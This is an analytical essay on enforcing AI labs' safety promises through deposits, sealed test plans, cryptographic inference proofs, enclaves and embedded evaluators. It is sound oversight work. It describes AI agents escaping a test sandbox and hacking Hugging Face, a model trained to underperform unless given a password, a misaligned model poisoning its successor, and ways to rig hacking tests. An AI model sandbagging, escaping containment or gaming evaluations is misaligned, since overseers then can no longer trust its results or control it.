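A lab can make its tester forfeit money by cutting off access to the model being tested. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other special access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic revoked a different OpenAI team's access shortly afterwards, claiming that OpenAI had violated Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated. If a lab revoked access halfway through a test backed by deposits, the contract would record only that the tester had published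 nothing, and the tester would forfeit money to the lab that had shut it out. Labs that test each other would therefore need a neutral host for the models, or a separate deposit to back the promise of access.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its report shows how much detail a test plan has to settle in advance. In one test of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, the Claude models did better with step-by-step reasoning switched off than with it on, so a lab that could choose the setting afterwards could influence its score. In another, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. A contract based on the raw score would have included those mistakes, but a lab allowed to correct its own score could correct too much, so the plan has to specify who makes corrections and by what rule.

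A threshold can be badly chosen even if the grading is right. On tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact), the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. A model that refused every question would meet a threshold based only on the number of false answers.

OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons because each lab knew its own models better and had different access to them. Three labs that want to apply the same threshold need the same testing tools. The report recommends more standardization and suggests that independent evaluators, including the US and UK government institutes, could help.

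### Promises to hold back

Many of the most important promises are about what a lab will not do, such as "we will not release an unsafe model". A claim-or-refund payment needs a witness, which this promise lacks. Lab A can prove that it published a report by pointing to the report, but to prove that it released nothing unsafe, it would have to account for every model it has and everyone who has used one, for as long as the promise lasts.

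The word "unsafe" is also a problem, because no program can decide what it covers. The labs could replace it with "completed more than 5 of the 100 tasks in the sealed plan". The contract could then check a number, but A still cannot prove that it did *not* release such a model.

An obvious fix is to pay out the deposit if someone proves a breach. A locks up 200 until the end of the year. If anyone proves before then that A released a model that had failed the test, the contract pays out the money. Otherwise A gets it back. In software, this is an ordinary claim-or-refund payment with A as the sender and the proof as the witness.

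Under the repair, a lab that promised to publish loses its deposit if it stays silent. This removes the incentive for secrecy that comes with a promise to hold back, where a lab keeps its deposit as long as nobody can prove it broke the promise.

Some breaches would leave a proof that a program could check. If A released the failed model's weights for public download, a rival could hash the files and show that the fingerprint matched the evaluator's. A could avoid this by changing one of the model's billions of weights, which would alter the fingerprint but leave the model practically the same. If A let customers use the model only through its own servers, outsiders would have no weights to hash.

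### Who could prove a breach?

Rival labs have the strongest motive because they would collect the money, but they can see only what A offers to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research thinks testing the finished model could not have caught this.

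A lab has the best evidence about itself but the least reason to share it. Axios reported that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in that incident. If a lab could lose a deposit because of what it disclosed, it would have a reason to disclose less.

That leaves embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have both access and independence. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wants them to check whether a lab keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An embedded evaluator could sign a statement that A had broken the agreement, and the contract could release the money when it received that signature.

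This would work technically, but the contract would check only who signed. The evaluator would act as an adjudicator, deciding whether A had broken its promise. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator should also receive no share of a forfeit, because it would then earn money by finding breaches.

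Evaluators' access also differs between labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September 2026 White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which can mean many things. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but argued that it fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. If evaluators can see more at lab A than at lab B, the same breach is more likely to cost A its deposit. Unless the agreement required equal access from all labs, it would penalize the more open ones.

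Evaluators could also help turn a promise not to do something into a promise to publish. Every month, A would have to post a statement in which its evaluator confirmed finding no breach, and A would lose part of its deposit for each missing statement. A therefore could not protect its deposit by locking the evaluator out. The evaluator could still miss a breach, however, and it would have a lot of power over A because it could cost A money by declining to sign.

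Another approach is to block the forbidden act, so that nobody has to prove later that it happened. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in which software allows an operation only after checking a proof that the operation complies with a contract. The guarantee depends on the system covering every relevant change, including changes from outside, so someone has to restrict what the agent can reach. This is feasible when an operator controls the agent's tools, but a lab controls its own computers and could copy a model to a server that the software did not guard.

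### Related proposals

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) proposes part of this scheme. It calls on labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, but does not mention a deposit or any other penalty. Any such agreement between competitors raises antitrust questions.

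If-then commitments, which Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, are the most developed of these ideas. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A lab could deploy such a model only where a determined actor would "reliably fail" to get that advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A lab that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

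A deposit could support the "if" half by making the lab run the test and publish the result. That result would still be indirect evidence, because the ideal experiment would have novices try to build real weapons. Evaluators instead use easier and safer tasks and leave a margin for error. The "then" half is a promise to hold back, and no program can check whether someone would reliably fail.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, counted twelve companies that had published policies of this kind, out of twenty that had agreed to. OpenAI's policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, safety experts argued the models involved might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own rules called for a temporary pause in development.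 In August, OpenAI slowed the release of another model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document containing that threshold at the same time. A sealed plan would keep a lab from changing the threshold for a test already under way, but it would not determine what the contract should do when the lab itself cannot tell whether its model has crossed the threshold.

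In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) asked how several developers could pause together after one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deposits could back the duty to report the finding, but pausing is again a promise not to do something. Each lab would also have a stake in its rivals' tests, because one bad result would require every lab to pause.

That makes the choice of evaluator important. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* predicts that, unless the law requires labs to use a particular auditor, each lab will look for one that seems competent but is lax enough to let the lab influence the outcome. In the three-lab scheme, the labs choose an evaluator together before they deposit any money, so A cannot switch to a friendlier one later, although all three could still agree on a lenient one at the start.

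AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' commitments, recommends conditional commitments for actions that would be costly and ineffective if one lab took them alone. A lab would promise to act if it got assurance that all the other leading labs would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. Deposits could partly provide it, because no lab is bound until all have paid, and each can see on the ledger that its rivals have money at stake. The deposits may still be too small to make those rivals comply.

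The closest formal precedent is a game-theoretic model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Developers can promise to act safely in every round, and the promise takes effect only if all of them agree. A developer that breaks its promise may be punished by the developer that kept its word or by an outside institution such as the European Union. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, as can a lab that never deposits in the three-lab scheme. But when a lab has made a deposit, nobody has to impose the punishment afterwards.

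Assurance contracts, such as pledges on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, also bind people only if enough others join. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* applies this idea to individual researchers, who would pledge to step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all the leading labs made the same pledge.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, come nearest to combining such a promise with software that enforces it. They list escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as ways for AI agents to make credible commitments, and they expect smart contracts to be among the more useful in the short term. In an example close to the labs' problem, future agents that run AI companies could agree not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, "so long as others do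 the same". They do not propose deposits between today's labs, but such deposits would share a limit they identify, which is that a smart contract is no use for an agreement about the outside world unless it has a reliable digital connection to the facts. In the three-lab scheme, the only such connection is the evaluator's signature.

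## What can be proved about a safety test without trusting the lab?

In the three-lab scheme, the contract pays out on the evaluator's signature, but if lab C offers access to its model only through its own servers, the evaluator sees only the text they return. C could seal the fingerprint of its new model and have a weaker model answer, which would help it pass a hacking test. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an evaluator also has no way to confirm that customers later get the model it tested.

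Cryptography and specialized hardware can supply some of the missing evidence, but each tool proves only one narrow claim, which is easy to mistake for a broader one.

### Fixing the plan and the model in advance

The evaluator posts a hash of the test plan on the ledger, which records the time. When the evaluator later reveals the plan, anyone can confirm that this exact file existed by the recorded time. They have to trust the hash function and the ledger's clock, but not the lab or the evaluator. This takes one ledger entry, however long the plan is.

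An evaluator who wanted to help C could seal ten plans with ten different thresholds and later open one whose threshold C meets, so the contract must accept only one plan per test. The seal also doesn't stop the evaluator from showing C the tasks in February.

The claim to prove about the model is that C had chosen these weights by 1 March. C will not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot recompute an ordinary hash of the whole file. A fingerprint that lets C prove things about parts of the file is more useful, and one way to build it is a *Merkle tree*. C cuts the file into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. To show that a block belongs to the file, C reveals the block and one hash per level, or about 30 hashes for a billion blocks.

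FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, uses a fingerprint that also hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that the fingerprint took 39 minutes to compute for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights), or roughly 6 seconds per billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion for models of up to 13 billion, though the hardware may differ. The lab computes FlashProve's fingerprint once per model, and it then covers about 16 million requests.

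C could still fingerprint an old model that it has no plans to release. A model's behaviour also depends on more than its weights, so the fingerprint in the three-lab scheme includes the lab's instructions and filters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, also seals the number formats and the rule for choosing each word.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

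A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of multiplications and additions. An evaluator with the model's weights could check this arithmetic by repeating it. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the lab convince someone without the weights that it did the arithmetic correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages such proofs into certificates showing that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public questions.

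The lab first records every intermediate number in the calculation and seals the record. It then has to prove that the numbers obey the model's equations. Many systems do this with *sumcheck*, a protocol that reduces a claim about a huge table to a claim about one number.

Suppose the lab claims that a table of 2ⁿ numbers adds up to *S*. The protocol treats the table as a polynomial *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) whose values at 0s and 1s are the entries. The lab sends a polynomial *g*₁(*X*), which should be the sum of *g*(*X*, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) over all 0/1 values of *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. The checker confirms that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *S* and picks a random number *r*₁. The lab must then show that the sum with *x*₁ = *r*₁ is *g*₁(*r*₁). Each round removes one variable. After *n* rounds, only one value of *g* is left to check, and the lab opens it from the sealed record.

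If *S* is wrong, the lab has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random *r*₁ almost certainly leaves the lab with another false claim to defend and, after the last round, a value it cannot open. A table of a trillion numbers takes only 40 rounds. To check equations, the lab proves that a randomly weighted total of all their errors is zero. Instead of getting the random numbers from a live checker, the lab can derive them from a hash of its own earlier messages, so anyone can verify the proof later.

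Systems differ in exactly what they prove. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves, roughly, "These sealed weights, run in whole-number arithmetic, produced exactly this reply to this prompt with this random seed." By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, showing that the weights rank it highest after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

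These differences matter in a hacking test, where C benefits if its model fails. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply, so C could end the text just before the model's attack succeeds. Sable also proves that the model stopped where its rules required. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so they may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. If C chose the random seed, it could try seeds until the model failed. Sable derives the seed from a number supplied by the client, here the evaluator, whereas FlashProve does not check random choices.

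These proofs also depend on whole-number arithmetic. Labs normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on the chip and the order of operations, and one changed token can change everything after it. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by proving the computations of a whole-number version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's version ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, its scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Even a difference this small could matter, because with a threshold of 5 tasks out of 100, one or two tasks can decide the outcome. C could remove the doubt by releasing the whole-number version instead of the original. Solberg's software for running whole-number models was about as fast as a common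 8-bit version when serving one request, and 79% as fast when serving 32.

Song instead proves statements about the floating-point model that the provider runs, by checking a random sample of the computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 1/2 and *k* = 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of ever passing. But the scheme guarantees nothing when σ is below the chosen threshold, so at the default setting a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every reply and still pass.

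That may be acceptable against the cheating Song has in mind, in which a provider saves money by running a cheaper model. But a lab that wants its model to fail a hacking test need only change a few tokens, perhaps one character in a working command. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the cost by about 6.6, and changing 10% of a reply is still more than enough to make the model fail.

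These proofs require trust in the proof software and its cryptographic assumptions, but not in a chip maker. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to check FlashProve's protocol. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

Someone also has to vouch for the inputs. In a hacking test, the model sends commands to a target machine and reads the responses. The proof takes these responses as given, so if C ran the target, it could answer every command with "connection refused" and still prove each of the model's replies. Song leaves the truth of such outside information out of scope, so the evaluator has to run the target.

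### Running the test in a protected enclave

Hardware can cover more of the test. An *enclave* is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the program inside it and signs the hash with a secret key that the owner cannot extract. This is called *attestation*. Anyone who trusts the chip maker's key then has evidence that this program ran in an enclave and gave this output.

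Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this to benchmarks:

1. The enclave starts, creates a fresh encryption key and publishes an attestation that covers both the key and the software.
2. The lab and the evaluator check the attestation. The lab then uploads its encrypted weights, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted test code and tasks.
3. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area, so that malicious code in an upload cannot tamper with the enclave's own software or with the hashes it has already taken. The evaluator's test code produces the score, so a flaw in that code can still make the score wrong.
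4. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the tasks to a single score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

C never sees the tasks, and the evaluator never sees the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would require showing C the tasks, because C has to run its model on them. The attestation also covers the grading program, which a proof of the model's replies does not. After release, the same method can give each customer a signed statement that their reply came from the model that received this score.

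Everyone still has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in this prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on several vendors' hardware, so parties can choose which attestation to believe. However, the weights or the tasks could also leak from each additional enclave.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A cloud customer may accept that risk, but C might own the building that houses the chip and have a strong reason to tamper with it, so the labs would do better to run the test in a neutral data centre. Song adds that this kind of attestation does not cover TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips of Google and Amazon, so a lab that relies on them would have to move its model to other hardware for the test.

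Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress their model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the original. An enclave can prove that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that it is equally good at hacking, and a weaker copy would tend to help the lab pass.

### The cost of a verifiable test

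| System | Source | Largest model | Cost of running it | Cost of checking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Pogorelec | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used per token | About 110 tokens a second on one H100; 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | 19 MB per 1,024-token request; 17 seconds |
| Sable | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times normal | 141 MB; 19 seconds |
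| FlashProve-Next | Song | 0.6 billion, with partial tests on up to 30 billion | 450 seconds per proof | 8 MB; about 10 milliseconds |
| Attestable Audits | Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens; about 48 times the GPU price | A signature check |

Most of the last system's cost comes from running on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Running on the same processor without an enclave cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio of these two costs. Adding the enclave raised the cost by a further factor of about 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves. At the time, however, an enclave could not span several GPUs, which limited the size of the model.

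Zero-knowledge proofs for large models have become much faster to produce. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve runs at 110 tokens a second on a 400-billion-parameter model, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds, while the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens.

Weaker checks take far less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an older system, to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own protocol sealed the record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. But the protocol reveals only the values along a path through the network, and the proof has to include the weights on that path, which a lab with a closed model may not want to disclose.

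Even the full proofs are affordable for a test with short answers. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, so 100 tasks would cost $6.40 and take about two and a half hours on one GPU. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so a lab with a closed model would need something like FlashProve.

Proofs are harder to produce for long tasks. A model that spends hours breaking into a network can read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, while the longest sequence measured is 16,384 tokens for Sable and 1,024 for FlashProve. Part of the proving work grows with the square of the sequence length, so proving a long hacking attempt takes more computation than proving many short answers with the same total length. For now, an enclave seems more practical for such tests.

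### Putting the release behind a proof

The Airlock, the software in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, also relies on attestation. An AI agent works inside the Airlock, which checks a proof before it allows an operation, and both parties use attestation to verify which version is running. In the labs' case, the Airlock could hold C's only copy of the weights and allow their release only with a proof that the evaluator's report showed at most 5 completed tasks for the same fingerprint.

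The parties describe each operation by a relation *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which holds if the system can pass through state *s*′ when the operation starts from state *s* with input *i*. A second formula, *C*(*s*′), holds if the state complies with the contract. Before an operation runs, the agent must prove:

∀*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′)

Every state that the description allows must comply. The agent must also prove that the description allows at least one state. Otherwise, an operation that the description omits would pass automatically.

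To cover every relevant change, *D* must include every state the system reaches during a permitted operation, though it may include others. Outside changes include a price changing or a hotel cancelling while the agent is making a booking.

For C, outside changes would include an engineer copying the weights from a forgotten backup. If *D* leaves this out, the proof can be valid while the failed model is already in use elsewhere, but if *D* includes it, the agent can never prove that no unauthorized release will happen, and the Airlock blocks everything. C and its rivals would first have to make sure that no other copy existed, which the proof checker cannot do.

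The states are also only observations, meaning what the agent's tools would report, so the same state can fit several situations in the world. For conditions that no formula captures, the parties name an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true.

### One test from start to finish

C's hacking test might combine all of these tools. On 1 March, the evaluator seals the plan, and C seals a fingerprint of its weights, instructions and filters. In late March, both upload their files to an enclave in a neutral data centre. The target machines are also inside the enclave. The evaluator supplies the random seeds, and the enclave runs the 100 tasks and publishes a signed score of 11.

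C then gives the evaluator zero-knowledge proofs for the replies that are short enough, in case someone has broken into the enclave. C needs the tasks to produce these proofs, but it can no longer train on them without changing the fingerprint. Checking only a few replies would be unreliable. To lower the score from 11 to 5, a cheater has to falsify at least six replies, and a random sample of ten would miss all six about 52% of the time.

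C opens its report on 26 April or forfeits its deposit. If it opens the report, an outsider can then establish that:

- nobody changed the tasks, the grading or the threshold after 1 March;
- C had chosen the tested weights by the same date;
- those weights produced the recorded replies, with seeds that C did not choose;
- the agreed grading program counted 11 completed tasks;
- C has published that count.

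The first two points depend on the hash function and the ledger, and the grading also depends on the chip maker. The outsider doesn't need to trust the chip maker for the replies that C proved, but still has to trust that the evaluator didn't leak the tasks before 1 March, when C could still have trained its model on them.

C can continue to provide evidence after release by attaching proofs to a random sample of its replies to customers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin mentions regulators checking that a provider's chips serve only approved models. That check would also require an inventory of C's chips, because C could prove one reply while running another model elsewhere.

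### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose C's model had completed 3 tasks instead of 11, with every proof and signature in order. The model could still be dangerous, because it might deliberately underperform in evaluations, a possibility Schnabl and colleagues mention. For example, C could train it to hack competently only when a password comes before the request. None of the 100 tasks contains the password, so the model would fail nearly all of them, and the proof would correctly confirm that the sealed weights produced those failures. The proof only verifies the arithmetic, so it can't be used to detect that C trained the model to behave this way.

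The same could happen without bad intent if the tasks are weak or unrepresentative, or if a customer uses better instructions and tools to get much more out of the model than the evaluator did. If C publishes the weights, someone can also train the model further. C's report does not cover the new model, even though most of its ability may come from the model that passed.

The tools can establish that a specific set of model weights completed 3 of 100 tasks under recorded conditions. Calling the model safe is a prediction about how it will respond to new requests from people with other tools and more time. A contract can check that 3 is below the limit of 5, but the labs and the evaluator have to decide whether a score below 5 on these tasks is good enough evidence for that prediction.

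## What happens when a breach has to be judged rather than computed?

Deposits work in cryptography partly because a cheater has few options. In the two-lab protocol, P2 can publish a false secret in place of T2, but the false secret will not open the sealed value, so the ledger treats P2 as if it had stayed silent. Cryptographers can extend this to a whole computation by requiring each party to attach to every message a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed program. The other parties discard any message without a valid proof. A cheater can then only follow the program or stop, and it loses its deposit if it stops. This is called bounded deviation, because any departure from the program is either exposed by a failed proof or amounts to an abort.

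A firm can break the spirit of a promise while sending every required message on time.

### Ways around a promise

The simplest way to avoid a penalty is to leave a model out of the scheme. Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests to Gallagher that users had been running an unannounced model. If so, a contract that held only the fingerprint of Gemini 3 Pro would have shown nothing wrong.

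A firm can also read its promise narrowly. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity, which on Gallagher's reading should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not ambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

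If the promise covers only release, the lab can still use the model internally. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model used this way might try to poison its successor. A lab can also choose a test its model will easily pass, or change its policy shortly before the policy would restrict it.

A deposit contract helps with late changes, because the lab cannot rewrite the contract alone once the money is locked. But it may make the other problems worse. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A large deposit would add to that pressure.

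### A coding model and a 50% threshold

A dispute over one of xAI's models in 2025 shows how hard it can be to apply even a numerical promise. On 20 August, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that made deploying a system conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting. An answer counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently.

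Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But the card also said that xAI ran most of the usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. It suggested that xAI's safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer every query that showed no clear criminal intent.

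The Information reported this as a violation, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that the threshold applied to every deployment, whatever the model's capabilities or use. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

xAI had a better defence than the one it gave. The framework ends with a section on deployment decisions, in which xAI promises to "balance various factors" and allows that the benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks found by a benchmark. A lawyer could argue that a coding model is such a type. However, xAI's example there is a release of a cybersecurity model to trusted parties, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 was available through outside partners and a programming interface for businesses.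 Breach seems the better reading of the text, but the other reading is arguable, and a program could not choose between them.

Suppose xAI had backed the threshold with a deposit. If the contract covered every model xAI deployed, a program could have compared 71.9 with 50 and taken the deposit. But if it covered only "general-purpose systems", someone would have had to decide whether the coding model was one.

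The framework's other threshold was just as open to argument. xAI promised an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries, but didn't specify whether the limit applied when users tried to trick the system. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model's filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries, but 20% when the queries also contained an attack on the filter. The model might have refused some of the queries that got through, so these are not exactly answer rates, but xAI's compliance could easily depend on whether the limit covered such attacks.

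Enforcing the honesty threshold might not have made anyone much safer, because an adjudicator can apply a weak rule correctly and still let a dangerous model through. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The AI Lab Watch post argues that models will often recognise scenarios like this as tests, and that a willingness to lie on request has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals.

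xAI later moved away from the rule. Grok 4.1 scored 49% in its reasoning mode and 46% without it, just under the limit. In December, xAI (2025) repeated the threshold word for word in a new framework. By April 2026, it was using "a modified version" of MASK, on which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27%, without explaining the modification. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June has no number in its section on loss of control, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment". A deposit tied to a sealed copy of the original test would have kept the test fixed for the length of the contract, but xAI would then have had to agree to another deposit under the same rule.

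### Faults that people have to agree on

Blockchain developers already separate these kinds of fault. On Ethereum, the computers that approve new blocks lock up deposits. If one of them signs two conflicting blocks, anyone can submit the two signatures, and the software takes part of that computer's deposit without relying on a witness. It is harder to penalize a computer that deliberately ignores someone's transactions, because the ledger does not show whether the computer ever received them.

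EigenLayer, a project that lets people use Ethereum deposits to back other services, calls a fault *objective* if software can prove it, and *intersubjective* if software cannot prove it but reasonable observers would agree that it happened. Some faults are neither, because only the victim saw them.

A missing test report is an objective fault. The xAI dispute is at best intersubjective, because the framework and the score were public and outsiders could read both and try to agree. If a lab secretly uses a failed model on its own servers, outsiders can't judge the breach until someone inside produces evidence. The choice of adjudicator therefore depends on which breaches the labs want to cover.

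| Adjudicator | Who would pay | What it could see | How a lab could capture it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluator | The labs, preferably through a shared fund | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | Restrict its access or offer it other work |
| Arbitration panel | The labs in the dispute | What the parties submit | Favour arbitrators who want to be chosen again |
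| Token-holder vote | The disputing parties, through fees | Public evidence | Buy enough tokens |
| AI judge | The disputing parties, through computing costs | The files it receives | Influence its training or practise against it |

### Embedded evaluators as judges

Embedded evaluators could see the most. Since Amodei proposed them in September 2026, labs have given them quite different terms.

Anthropic has six METR employees in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

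OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access only to what it needs to answer the agreed questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Under one of OpenAI's conditions, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If a deposit depended on the findings and an engineer told an evaluator that the lab had used a forbidden model, the lab could protect its deposit by declining to confirm the statement. Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions. A deposit agreement could also instruct the adjudicator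 to count such a refusal against the lab.

Redactions are easier to handle. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. An adjudicator could attach a similar statement to a ruling.

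A lab can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR lists several AI companies that have given it access to their models, and tokens to run them, for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that relies on such access risks losing it if it rules against the provider. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may be useful for safety, but it leaves Goodfire poorly placed to decide whether OpenAI should lose its deposit.

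To reduce this dependence, all the labs could pay into a fund before testing starts, and the agreement could guarantee the evaluator access for the full term. The evaluator would still share offices with the people it was judging. Its job could also be narrower than ruling on a breach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify in public. Under a deposit scheme, the evaluator could establish what happened and leave someone outside the lab to decide what the promise meant.

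### Panels, votes and machines

An arbitration panel could take on that second job. In a common arrangement, each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. The panel could hear the evaluator as a witness and read confidential documents. Its main weakness is that few people understand both contracts and model testing. Most of them would expect to work with the same few labs again, and a lab that often went to arbitration could learn whom to pick. The labs could instead appoint the whole panel for a fixed term at fixed pay, before anyone knew who would be accused.

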